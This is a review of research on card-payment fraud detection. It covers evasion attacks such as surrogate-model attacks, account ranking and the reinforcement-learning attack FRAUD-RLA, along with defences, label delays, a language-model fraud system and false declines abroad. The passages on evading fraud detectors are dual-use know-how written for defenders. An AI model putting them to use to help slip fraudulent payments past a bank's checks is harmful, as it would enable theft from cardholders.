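A fraudster who can read the victim's past payments can estimate many of the totals he otherwise couldn't see. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from a large Italian bank to test attacks that disguise fraud as a customer's normal behaviour. The attacks targeted BankSealer, which ranks payments by how far they depart from a customer's habits. The 2020 study extended this work to six detectors, including BankSealer, which a bank was using at the time.

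In the 2020 study, the hypothetical attacker has infected the victim's device with malware and can see a month of payments, about 18 on average. He also has old records from the same bank or another, which he uses to train a surrogate detector. He then generates possible payments with different amounts and times, discards those the surrogate flags, and submits the rest. The legitimate payments in the data were real, but the researchers had to create the fraudulent ones, both to train the detectors and to attack them.

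Each detector flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, because the researchers assumed a bank's staff could inspect about that many. This makes the comparison fairer than in many studies, since no detector could do better just by flagging more payments.

In one scenario, the attacker knew nothing about the target model and tried to make up to 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts. The table shows the results for three of the detectors. The recall figures come from a separate test with ordinary simulated frauds.

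| Detector | Recall before the attack | Average share of crafted payments that passed, per victim | Victims for whom the detector caught the attack | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% | €0.65 million |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% | €1.59 million |
| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% | €2.14 million |

BankSealer's 95% result is weak evidence of how well the attack worked, because the detector missed most ordinary frauds before anyone tried to evade it. Its recall was only 11.5% under the bank's own settings, which the researchers had kept and which mainly treated foreign payments as suspicious.

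The random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, is a better test. Only about 4% of ordinary frauds got past it, compared with 63% of the crafted payments. The 63% averages each victim's rate, so a victim with two crafted payments counts as much as one with 20. The random forest let through about 28% of the roughly €2.33 million the attacker tried to steal. It also flagged at least one payment for 93% of the victims, so a bank that froze each account at the first flag could have prevented some of the later losses.

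The random forest had fewer chances to detect the attack when the attacker made at most five payments of €15,000 per victim, and it caught the attack for 68% of victims.

Knowing more about the detector didn't always help the attacker. When Carminati and colleagues gave the attacker the records used to train the target, the average attack success rate for the random forest in the first scenario fell from 63% to 57%. With an exact copy of the detector, the attacker got every submitted payment through, almost by definition, since the attacker could check each payment before sending it.

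The attack's most demanding assumption is that the fraudster has malware on the customer's device. Lunghi's team argued in 2025 that infecting a device is much harder than buying or cloning a card, so the attack would be difficult to carry out on a large scale. They also cited evidence that most fraudsters don't seem to consider the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud on a newly stolen card.

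### Choosing the easiest accounts

A fraudster who has access to many accounts can also choose which ones to attack. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, tried to predict how much money someone could steal from each account undetected.

In one published test, researchers used about 3.2 million purchases from an online shopping platform. They trained a surrogate fraud detector on some customers' purchases, inserted simulated frauds into those customers' histories, and recorded how much money in fraud the surrogate missed for each customer. They then trained another model to predict that amount from a customer's spending pattern, used it to rank customers who were not in the training data, and attacked the top 100.

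The ranking helped crude attacks most. When the attacker chose the details of each purchase at random, 24% of the frauds passed on randomly selected accounts and 38% passed on the selected ones. The average amount stolen rose from €215 to €574. When he used an evasion attack designed to maximise profit, the average was already €2,747 on random accounts, and the ranking raised it to €3,602. (The abstract gives a profit gain of 54%, which doesn't match either of these results.)

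The attacks targeted models that look for unusual behaviour without having learned from confirmed frauds. The study measured the share of frauds that passed, the time to detection and the money stolen, but not how many genuine purchases the models flagged. The attackers' and defenders' data came from the same platform and period, which probably made prediction easier for the attackers than it would be for an outsider.

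A firm could use the same kind of ranking to protect vulnerable customers. Doytshman and colleagues suggest extra authentication, expert review or lower thresholds for these customers, but they didn't test any of these measures. With lower thresholds, the firm might flag many more genuine payments, because the vulnerable accounts tended to have irregular spending and their genuine payments may look unusual too.

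### FRAUD-RLA: learning from each attempt

The FRAUD-RLA attack, published in February 2025, doesn't need the victim's history or a set of past payments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The program has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked, because each attempt that fails is a fraud that didn't go through.

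Lunghi and colleagues write a payment as

*x* = ⟨*x*<sub>c</sub>, *x*<sub>k</sub>, *x*<sub>u</sub>⟩,

where *x*<sub>c</sub> contains the features the attacker controls, *x*<sub>k</sub> those he knows but can't change, and *x*<sub>u</sub> those he can't see. The detector *f* combines a machine-learning model with a rule. It returns 0 if both accept the payment and 1 if either rejects it. In each round, the attacker receives a new card with its own *x*<sub>k</sub> and *x*<sub>u</sub>, chooses *x*<sub>c</sub>, and submits the payment. His reward is 1 − *f*(*x*), so he gets 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't.

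The researchers treat this as a single-step, partially observable decision problem. It is single-step because each payment is a separate task, with no plan across payments. It is partially observable because the result also depends on features the attacker can't see, so two payments that look identical to him can have different outcomes.

The attacker's strategy, called a policy, is a small neural network. It takes the known features as input and produces a probability distribution over the features the attacker controls. The program draws a payment from this distribution. The network learns the average values of the controlled features and how they vary together. For instance, a large amount may pass at a luxury shop but not at a grocer's. The distribution is wide when the program is still trying many different payments and narrow when it mostly repeats what has worked.

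A method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy. A second network predicts the reward from the known features, and PPO compares the actual reward with that prediction. If the prediction is 0.3, a payment that passes counts as 0.7 better than expected, and one that fails counts as 0.3 worse. PPO raises the probability of choices that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It also limits how far each update can change the policy, because a few lucky payments could otherwise push it too far in one direction.

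The researchers used three sources of data:

- Simulated card payments, in which customers and card terminals have realistic running totals.
- About 250,000 real card payments made by Europeans in September 2013. To protect privacy, the publishers of these data had converted the original features into mathematical combinations with no clear meaning, so the researchers decided at random which ones the attacker could control, know or not see.
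- Artificial groups of points, at three levels of difficulty, which don't represent payments.

For each source, the researchers attacked a random forest and a neural network. They compared FRAUD-RLA with several versions of mimicry, a simpler attack that fills the features it controls with values similar to those in genuine payments. Unlike FRAUD-RLA, mimicry doesn't learn from failed attempts, but it had access to at least 1,000 past payments, while FRAUD-RLA had none.

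The table shows the average success rate from the first attempt onwards. "Full control" means the attacker can set every feature. For the simulated payments, "limited control" means he can't see or change the customer and terminal totals. For the real payments, it means he can't see half of the features and can see but not change another quarter.

| Payments and detector | Attacker's control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
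|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | Full | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, random forest | Limited | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | Full | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | Limited | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | Full | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Real, random forest | Limited | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | Full | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
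| Real, neural network | Limited | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

When the attacker had limited control, which is closer to a real fraudster's position, the choice of model made a large difference. On the simulated payments, the random forest and the neural network had almost the same recall on ordinary frauds (82% and 81%), so a firm that compared only recall would have no reason to prefer either. But FRAUD-RLA got 28% of its payments past the random forest and 97% past the neural network.

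The random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds without any attack, so the 28% is also less impressive than it looks. The attacker learned very little from 4,000 attempts in that setting.

Against the neural network, the attack did slightly better with limited control than with full control, possibly because the program had fewer values to learn. Random forests weren't always hard to beat. With the same limits as for the real payments, FRAUD-RLA succeeded against them in 61% of attempts on the hardest set of artificial data, but in only 3% and 7% on the two easier sets.

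### Would FRAUD-RLA work on a live system?

The researchers say FRAUD-RLA isn't ready to use against a real system. Some of its assumptions make the attacker's task too easy, while others make it too hard.

The attack requires many cards because, in the study's model of fraud detection, a refusal blocks the card as well as the payment. At a success rate of 28%, the fraudster would lose 2,880 cards in 4,000 attempts against the random forest. Against the neural network, the fraudster would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts and 120 over all 4,000. A well-supplied criminal group might accept losing 120 cards, but probably not 2,880.

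In the study, the attacker also learns immediately and with certainty whether each attempt succeeded. A real firm may approve a payment and block the card later, so a program that counted every approval as a success would sometimes learn from incorrect results. The study leaves delayed feedback for future work.

Another simplification is that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. On a live system, each attempt can raise the running totals that the detector uses to score the next one. The firm may also retrain its model during the attack, while the study's detectors stay the same. The attack doesn't yet handle categorical features, such as the type of shop, which are common in payment data.

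In other ways, the study's detectors are stricter than a firm could use in practice. The researchers balanced their data so that half of the payments were fraudulent. Based on the reported precision and recall, the random forest for simulated payments flagged about 4% of genuine ones. At that rate, the invented firm from the first section would have about 43,000 false alarms per million payments, instead of 4,995. A real firm would have to flag fewer payments, which would make it easier for fraud to pass. The study's rule is also strict, since it rejects any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data.

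Because of these differences, readers can't use the test results to predict how often an attack would succeed against a live system. The comparison between detectors is more useful because it gives firms a good reason to test their own models with an attack that learns, even if the percentages would be different.

### Valid payments and editable fields

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *FraudBench* how much the rules of a test can change its result. They compared attacks that could change anything, attacks that had to produce valid records, and attacks that had to produce valid records by changing only fields an attacker could plausibly edit. They counted attacks that changed the model's decision and left a valid record.

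Their most striking result comes from loan data, where a valid record must have a monthly instalment that matches the loan's amount, interest rate and length. When the researchers ran an unrestricted attack and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they kept the records valid throughout and changed only editable fields, the average was 2,832.3. The first method found so few because it rarely produced valid records, but a tester who used it might conclude that the model was nearly immune.

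The results for online card payments were quite different. Keeping the records valid during the attack raised the number of successes from 0 to 93.7, but limiting the attacker to editable fields reduced it to 4.3. The attacker couldn't edit many of the fields that the model relied on most.

### Which defences have researchers tested?

One possible defence is adversarial training, in which the firm adds crafted payments, labelled as fraud, to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Zeng and colleagues compared it with input clipping and an ensemble. Clipping pulls extreme values back into a normal range before the model calculates a score. The ensemble averaged the scores of a neural network, a set of decision trees and a simpler statistical model.

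The table gives each detector's PR-AUC under attack, which summarises its precision at different levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1. The first three columns of results are for a neural network. For the real card payments from 2013, the attacker could change any feature, because the features' meanings are unknown. In the other rows, the attacker could change only editable fields and had to produce valid records.

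| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online card payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

Adversarial training helped on three of the four datasets, most clearly on loans. On online and simulated card payments, the gains were modest compared with the variation between the study's three runs, so the evidence that it helps with payments is weaker. Input clipping did not help on any dataset, and the ensemble was best on one dataset and very poor on the others.

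The test also favoured adversarial training, because the researchers trained the model against the same kind of attack they later used to test it. In their 2023 review, Lunghi and colleagues say that training against one type of attack typically doesn't guarantee protection against others. They also describe distillation, a defence for neural networks that a later attack defeated.

Zeng's results don't show how many genuine payments each defence would flag. Lunghi's 2023 paper argues that defences tend to reduce accuracy, and that a firm that overestimates the threat may get too many false alarms, but it doesn't measure this.

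A defence against evasion attacks could be a bad choice if few fraudsters use them, because it may add many false alarms for each extra fraud it catches. Suppose the invented firm adopts a defence that raises its false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, which adds 999 false alarms per million payments. If 50 of its 1,000 frauds use evasion attacks and the defence catches 20 more of them, the firm gets about 50 extra false alarms for each extra fraud caught. If 500 of the frauds use such attacks and the defence catches 200 more, it gets about five, which could make the same defence a good choice.

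Another option is to make the model rely more on features that the attacker can't control. The low number of successes on online card payments and the random forest's result on simulated payments suggest that this could work. But including such features isn't enough. The neural network had the same hidden totals as the random forest, and FRAUD-RLA still got past it 97% of the time. Lunghi's team said in 2025 that they were studying how to train models to prioritize these features. However, the amount and other features the attacker controls also help catch ordinary fraud, so a model that gave them less weight might miss more of it. New customers also have little history for the model to use instead.

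A firm can also limit the number of attempts. The FRAUD-RLA results suggest which detectors this might help, although the study didn't test it. Against the random forest with full control, the attacker's average success rate was 15% over the first 300 attempts but 75% over 4,000, so stopping it early would have prevented most of its learning. Against the neural network, the rate was 72% over the first 300, so the limit would have to be much lower.

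The firm would also need to recognise that the attempts came from the same person. A limit per card wouldn't stop someone who uses each card once. A limit per IP address might stop them, unless they changed addresses, but it could also block honest customers who share a connection at an office or university.

Monitoring queries means looking for signs that someone is testing the model. A firm might notice that payments from different cards are gradually becoming more alike, or that an unusual number of payments fall just below a threshold. Some attack methods use fewer queries to avoid this monitoring. Genuine payments can form similar patterns, such as when thousands of fans buy tickets at the same price. Neither FRAUD-RLA nor FraudBench tested query monitoring, so their results can't show how early a firm would notice an attack or how many honest customers it would flag.

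## Why are detectors slow to recognise a new kind of fraud?

A fraudster doesn't need an evasion attack if his method isn't represented in the model's training data. He can keep using it until the firm notices the fraud, collects labelled examples, changes the detector and releases the new version.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) noted that most published detectors assumed every payment was accurately labelled as soon as the system had processed it. They proposed a more realistic set-up, in which investigators label 100 alerts a day and the firm learns the labels of all other payments a week later. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) described such a system in more detail, modelled on the one their industrial partner used every day.

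### The model has no examples

A fraud model learns from past payments that the firm has labelled fraudulent or genuine. It may still give a high score to a new kind of fraud that resembles an old one, but it will probably give a low score to one that looks more like ordinary shopping. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness, because investigators can only write them for methods they have already discovered.

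Genuine payments change too, which makes new fraud harder to notice. In the 2015 study, the share of alerts that turned out to be fraud fell sharply in December, and the researchers attributed this to cardholders' behaviour before Christmas. A firm that sees its detector getting worse can't tell straight away whether customers or fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

### Customers report fraud late

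Label delay varies a lot between systems. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives figures from a real detector for how long it took for cards to be blocked after their first fraud. Only 1% were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days.

Ant International, which handles payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants, waits much longer for fraud reports. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at payments from April and May 2026 and the fraud reports received by 26 October. Of those reports, 65.5% arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 and 93.9% within 90. The true delays are probably slightly longer, because these percentages leave out any reports that were still to come.

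The two measurements probably differ because they count different events. A bank can block a card after one phone call, but Ant International's figures count bank reports and chargebacks, which can take much longer to reach a payment company.

Firms can't wait forever, so they treat a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. If a firm had a 30-day limit and delays like Ant International's, it would at first label about a third of the frauds in those reports as genuine. Unless it corrected those labels before retraining, the next model would learn to treat this kind of fraud as normal.

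### Investigators mostly see what the detector flags

Investigators can label a payment as fraudulent or legitimate within a day by calling the cardholder about the alert. But they have time for only a few alerts, so they take the ones with the highest scores and may never see a new kind of fraud that the detector scores low. When they confirm a fraud, they usually also check the card's other recent payments, which can reveal frauds that the detector missed.

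Relying on these labels also distorts the firm's view of its detector. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates two problems. If the delay has nothing to do with the model's decisions or with which payments are fraudulent, the firm's measurements are merely out of date. If the model's decisions affect which payments get labels, the measurements are biased. A firm that looked only at its investigators' results could see steady precision while a new fraud passed unflagged. (The unknown outcomes of refused payments add to this bias.)

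### Old payments outnumber new ones

Even when investigators find the new fraud, their labels can have little effect on a detector trained mostly on older data. Dal Pozzolo's 2015 experiment used 21.8 million European card payments from September 2013 to January 2014, and 7.6 million from 2014. Each day, the researchers retrained a random forest on the latest seven days of investigators' labels and on 16 earlier days of payments. The 2013 data supplied 700 recent labels and roughly 2.6 million older ones. The program discarded most of the genuine payments to balance the training data, but about 4,900 older frauds still outnumbered the few hundred recent ones.

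The researchers trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the older payments, averaged their scores, and compared the result with this pooled model. The table shows the average precision of the 100 daily alerts.

| Training data | 2013 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Older payments only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Everything pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
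| Two models, scores averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The 700 recent labels were more useful alone than mixed with millions of older ones. Averaging the two models raised precision by 10 to 13 points without any new data.

To test abrupt drift, the researchers joined October 2013 to September 2014 as if one month followed the other. The pooled model's precision fell from 75.8% to 39.1%, while the averaged models fell from 78.8% to 59.4%. September may have been a harder month, which could explain part of both falls but not why the gap between the methods grew from 3 points to 20. In another pairing of months, precision rose after the change, so drift doesn't always make a detector worse.

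These experiments measured precision across all frauds, not the time taken to recognise a new kind. They also assumed that every remaining label arrives after exactly seven days, which is optimistic compared with Ant International's figures.

### Testing and release take time

The system described in 2017 usually retrained its model once a day. Many firms can't release a new version that quickly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that regulated institutions also have a deployment delay, because they put software through strict quality checks and manual validation. These checks are useful because a faulty model could start refusing thousands of honest customers overnight.

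### An invented example: 45 days or six

Suppose a new pattern causes 200 frauds a day of €150 each, so the bank and its customers lose €30,000 a day. Victims dispute the payments after 30 days, and the model needs 1,000 labelled cases to learn the pattern. The bank has those cases after 35 days, when victims have disputed all the frauds from the first five days. Retraining and release take up to 10 more days. The attack therefore runs for about 45 days and costs €1.35 million.

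Suppose investigators identify 20 of the frauds each day and write a rule once they have 100. Reaching 100 takes five days and releasing the rule takes one more, so the loss is €180,000.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Days until the detector responds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | €1,350,000 |
| The model needs 500 cases | 42.5 | €1,275,000 |
| Retraining and release take one day | 36 | €1,080,000 |
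| Disputes arrive after 15 days | 30 | €900,000 |
| Investigators write a rule after 100 cases | 6 | €180,000 |

These sums assume that the attack continues at a steady rate, that the old detector stops none of it, that the repair stops all of it, and that nobody recovers any money. They also assume that every victim waits exactly 30 days to report the fraud, which is too pessimistic for many banks. If 30% of victims reported it within a day, the bank would get at least 60 labels a day and collect the 1,000 cases it needs in under 18 days. The retrained model would then be ready within 28 days.

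The six-day figure depends heavily on investigators finding 20 cases a day, which they might do through customers' phone calls or other alerts on the same cards. If they found only two a day, they would need 50 days to collect 100 cases, and the rule would arrive after the retrained model.

### Faster labels and more frequent retraining

A bank can get labels sooner by asking customers in its app whether they recognise a payment. This interrupts honest customers, though it doesn't raise the detector's false positive rate, and a victim who still believes the scammer will confirm the payment.

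Checking random payments would help little. If the bank in the example handles a million payments a day, only one in 5,000 belongs to the new pattern, so an investigator who checked 100 random payments a day would find one about every 50 days. Dal Pozzolo's team argued in 2017 that investigators would ignore requests to check random payments, because each check takes time away from riskier ones.

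More frequent retraining only helps once the labels exist. It can also make a detector less stable, because a new model may produce higher or lower scores than the old one. If the bank keeps the same threshold, the false positive rate can jump.

Firms may also retrain when they don't need to. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports tests on general data streams rather than payments. Over 30 runs on one stream, a simple system retrained 510 times before the researchers introduced a change. A system that could also alert staff or return to an earlier model retrained 60 times. Some of this retraining may have been justified, because the streams were already drifting. In the same tests, removing the label delay improved results on one group of streams but worsened them on another, so faster labels don't guarantee a better model.

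Another approach is to reduce the number of labels a model needs. TRIDENT-Seq first learns general payment behaviour from 24.5 million unlabelled histories, then learns to recognise fraud from labelled ones. In the wallet business, it caught 27.8% of frauds after training on 76 labelled frauds, while the same model without the first stage caught 10.4% after training on all 732. Both flagged 0.5% of payments. However, the researchers also used a validation set with 807 labelled frauds to choose the model's settings, so a business with only 76 known frauds might not catch as many.

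Han and colleagues report that, in live use, the loss rate was 37.9% lower than under Ant International's previous system, with the same share of payments flagged. But the study didn't test how fast the model learns a new kind of fraud. In the 45-day example, even a model that needed just a handful of cases would save only about five days, because the first disputes would still take 30 days.

### Anomaly detection

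An anomaly detector looks for unusual payments and doesn't need examples of fraud, so it can respond on the first day of an attack. It also flags honest customers who do something unusual, such as buying furniture for a new house.

In the Italian bank study described earlier, the anomaly detector BankSealer missed most ordinary simulated frauds, while a random forest caught nearly all of them. The forest had the advantage of training on simulated frauds, so the comparison doesn't show which detector would do better against an unfamiliar kind of fraud. But it does suggest that replacing a trained model with an anomaly detector could let more known kinds of fraud through.

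Looking for unusual groups may produce fewer false alarms than looking for unusual individuals. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method that combines weak signals, such as signs of a disguised device, to find organised abuse. It needs no labels and, according to the paper, can produce results on the day of an attack. The method relies on organised fraudsters having to work at scale, so it would probably be less useful against someone who makes a few large payments.

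### Emergency rules

An emergency rule is fast because a person can write it from a few cases. But those cases may not show which details distinguish the fraud from genuine payments. Suppose the rule in the example stops all 200 frauds a day but also matches one genuine payment in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 genuine payments a day, or five for each fraud. The bank might accept that during an attack. Once the fraudsters change their method, the rule would no longer catch any fraud but would still flag about 1,000 genuine payments a day.

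An emergency rule should therefore have an expiry date, and somebody should check its false alarms every day until then. The bank can also limit the harm by using the rule to request step-up authentication instead of refusing payments, if the fraudster is unlikely to pass the extra check.

### Red-team cases as training data

A red team can give the model labelled examples of a new fraud method before any criminal has used it. This is the only one of these remedies that could eliminate the delay, provided the team correctly guesses what criminals will do.

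Simulated fraud that contains patterns created by the test itself can mislead a model. Suppose a red team makes all its payments from accounts it opened that month. The model may learn to treat new accounts as suspicious. It would then flag many new customers and still miss criminals who hijack old accounts.

A few hundred simulated payments will hardly affect a model that trains on millions. Lunghi and colleagues similarly argue that even a large group of criminals would struggle to add enough payments to corrupt the training data. A firm could give its simulated cases extra weight, but that would also magnify any mistakes in them. Before release, the firm should test the new model on real frauds and on genuine payments that resemble the simulated ones, because testing it only on more simulated fraud would hide such mistakes.

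### SR-Fraud

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested a system that uses language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to respond to new fraud. The system is meant for payments that an ordinary model and rules have already screened. One of the researchers works at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and another was an intern there.

One language model scores each payment before it settles. It reads the payment, up to 15 of the customer's earlier ones and a summary of any bursts of activity, then gives a risk level from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments at level 4 or 5. The model doesn't change during the test.

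A second language model works outside the live decision path. Once a week, it analyses past mistakes and suggests conditions that might separate fraud from genuine payments, such as a range of amounts or a type of device. A fixed program combines these conditions into rules and checks them against past outcomes. Accepted rules can block some level 3 payments or release some level 4 payments, but can't change any other decision.

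The program accepts a new blocking rule only if the rule would block at least eight extra payments, at least two of them fraudulent. The lower Wilson limit for the share of fraud among these extra payments must also be more than 1.15 times the first model's usual precision. For a release rule, the upper Wilson limit for the share of fraud among the released payments must be below the usual precision. These tests are fairly lenient because they use *z* = 1 instead of the more common 1.96. The program made 9,789 checks over the trial and accepted eight new blocking rules, without a formal correction for testing so many candidates.

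The researchers replayed nine weeks of real payments in order and released the outcomes after a two-week delay. The sample of 16,140 payments included all 813 confirmed frauds but only some of the genuine payments, so its precision and block rates don't apply to Coinbase's payments as a whole.

The main comparison was with CatBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. One version stayed fixed, and another was retrained every month. The table shows the difference from the fixed version in percentage points. All language-model results come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

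| System | Precision | Recall | Share of fraud value caught | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00% |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | 5.00% |
| Neural network that reads payment histories | −2.5 | +6.5 | +4.0 | 5.00% |
| Language model, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 | 2.16% |
| Language model with history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 5.97% |
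| Language model with unchecked written notes | −13.3 | +23.5 | +26.1 | 14.80% |
| SR-Fraud | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 6.08% |

The system with unchecked notes shows why the fixed program matters. Its language model wrote down lessons from past mistakes and used them directly, and the system blocked almost 15% of payments. With GPT-5.4 in place of Sonnet, it blocked 41%.

SR-Fraud also blocked more payments than CatBoost, which helped its recall. When Tan and colleagues let each system block 982 payments, SR-Fraud's recall was 3.7 points higher than the retrained CatBoost's, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 10.4. None of the differences between these two systems was statistically significant. Tan and colleagues conclude that SR-Fraud keeps its advantage when the number of blocks is equal, but they have good evidence for this only against the unchanged CatBoost.

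SR-Fraud did best in the eighth week, when a coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds. At the same number of blocks, it caught about 50 more of these frauds than the retrained CatBoost, a recall about 24 percentage points higher. Over all nine weeks it caught only about 30 more, so outside the attack it caught about 20 fewer.

The weekly rule updates can't have reflected this attack, because its outcomes arrived after the test had ended. Most of the advantage came from the first language model, which detected unusual behaviour in the customers' recent payments. Updating the rules every week instead of keeping the pre-test rules raised recall by only 0.5 points, although it raised the share of fraud value caught by 4.3 points. SR-Fraud is therefore better evidence for the value of comparing payments with recent history than for the value of learning quickly from mistakes.

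The results come from one private set of payments, and the researchers didn't repeat the full scoring run to see how much the language model's answers vary. The replay also kept later payments the same after SR-Fraud blocked one, but a real customer or fraudster might have tried again.

Speed could also be a problem, because about one decision in ten took more than two seconds, the limit Stripe gives its card-issuing clients to approve or decline a payment. Newer language models didn't improve detection. When the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as the first model, without the rules, recall fell by about 22 points. A firm using such a system would therefore need to retest it before accepting a provider's upgrade.

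## Why are honest cross-border payments flagged so often?

A detector that misses a new kind of fraud can also flag thousands of honest payments, especially cross-border ones. The extra scrutiny of cross-border payments is partly justified, because fraud is more common among them. But an honest payment can also look suspicious because the firm knows little about it, or because a rule treats the country itself as a warning sign.

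### How much more fraud is there across borders?

The best European figures come from payment firms' reports to their national authorities. According to the EBA and ECB, cross-border payments make up about 20% of card payments by number but around 70% of card fraud. With an overall card fraud rate of 0.015%, these rounded shares imply that roughly one in 2,000 cross-border card payments is fraudulent, compared with one in 18,000 domestic ones.

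By value, the fraud rate for cross-border card payments in 2024 was more than seven times the domestic rate. For card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area (EEA), it was 17 times the domestic rate. The cross-border rate was more than three times the domestic rate for credit transfers and 1.11 times for e-money.

The PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026) reports that 71% of European card fraud in 2023 was cross-border. This figure comes from the EBA, so it isn't a second, independent measurement. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks, leads the task force, but industry members wrote the document, and it doesn't necessarily represent the committee's views.

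The gap can be much wider in a single country. The Central Bank of Cyprus found that card fraud was about 24 times more likely in cross-border payments than in domestic ones, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). In the euro area as a whole, the number of fraudulent payments in the second half of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier, at nine million, and their value rose 8% to €1.9 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

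Weaker authentication explains some of the gap. EU law requires strong customer authentication for many payments within the EEA, but firms elsewhere may not have to use it. Among card payments to recipients outside the EEA, the fraud rate by number was four times higher without strong authentication than with it. But even the authenticated payments had a much higher fraud rate than card payments within the EEA. The EBA and ECB suggest that payment firms in different countries don't cooperate enough against criminals.

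These rates exclude fraud that detectors stopped. If detectors stop a larger share of cross-border attempts than domestic ones, the gap in attempted fraud is even wider.

### Evidence on false declines

False declines are much harder to count than fraud. Many published figures include every failed payment, whatever the cause, and many come from companies that sell a remedy.

The most direct evidence is a small experiment from 2018. In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020) describe 64 genuine purchases from two British online shops with four British cards, all belonging to one experimenter. The researchers varied the price (about $13 or $406), the browser data that reached the card issuer, and whether the customer was in Britain or Germany. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each change mattered.

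For a cheap purchase with normal browser data, the estimated chance of a refusal was below 5% from Britain and 50 to 60% from Germany. A refusal was almost certain if the customer was in Germany and either the price was high or the browser data had changed. The issuers could have asked for a password instead, but the estimated chance of that was only 20 to 25% for the cheap purchase from Germany.

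Moving to Germany multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 30, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few purchases (95% interval 5 to 293). The results also come from one cardholder, whose repeated test purchases may have made the issuers more suspicious. All the cards and shops were British, so the experiment shows what can happen when a traveller buys from a shop in their home country, but not when someone buys from a foreign shop.

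*Declined card transactions* covers far more payments, using combined data from merchants, processors and card networks. Hay and Saywell found that issuers and others declined 10% of domestic online card payments in the EEA and UK, and 18% of cross-border ones. These rates include declines for insufficient funds, technical errors and correctly identified fraud, so the 8-point gap doesn't measure the difference in false declines.

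American merchants report a similar pattern. PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news and research, and the payment company Nuvei surveyed 300 heads of payments or fraud at international online retailers. Of the US firms, 70% said their failure rates were higher for cross-border sales. These rates also include all failed payments, and the 70% figure doesn't show how large the difference was.

### What false declines cost

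Estimates of the total cost vary widely. PYMNTS's *Nearly 60% of Firms Say Failed Payments Are Expensive to Track* estimates that US online retailers lost $81 billion in sales to false declines in 2023, based on a survey of 300 executives conducted with the payment company Nuvei. FF News reports an Oxford Economics estimate of $42.4 billion for the US in 2022, commissioned by another payment company, Checkout.com. US online sales can't have grown enough in a year to explain a near doubling, so the methods must differ a great deal. More than 80% of the executives in the PYMNTS survey said they had difficulty working out why payments failed, so any estimate based on their answers is doubtful.

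An older study of a Spanish bank, BBVA, gives a clearer picture of who pays. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, compared BBVA's existing detector with a model that used summaries of each card's history, including the number of countries in which the customer had used it. At a recall of 89%, the existing detector's precision was 11.66%. The new model caught about as many frauds with 54% fewer false positives. (All the test payments came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point, so precision in the bank's ordinary traffic would have been lower.)

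Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the customers whose payments the detector wrongly flagged would not complete the purchase with the same card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on those sales. On these assumptions, a false positive cost the bank about €1.10 on average, while a fraud that the existing detector missed cost it about €26. If the customer does not buy, the merchant loses all its profit on the sale. An issuing bank therefore has less reason than the merchant to avoid false declines, and a merchant abroad may have no relationship with the bank through which to complain.

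The version of the new model with the fewest false positives would have cost the bank about €678,000, compared with €445,000 for the existing detector. It flagged only 53,592 genuine payments, while the existing detector flagged 289,124, but it missed more valuable frauds. The version with 54% fewer false positives took the amount of each payment into account and would have cost an estimated €255,000.

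### Why an honest foreign payment looks risky

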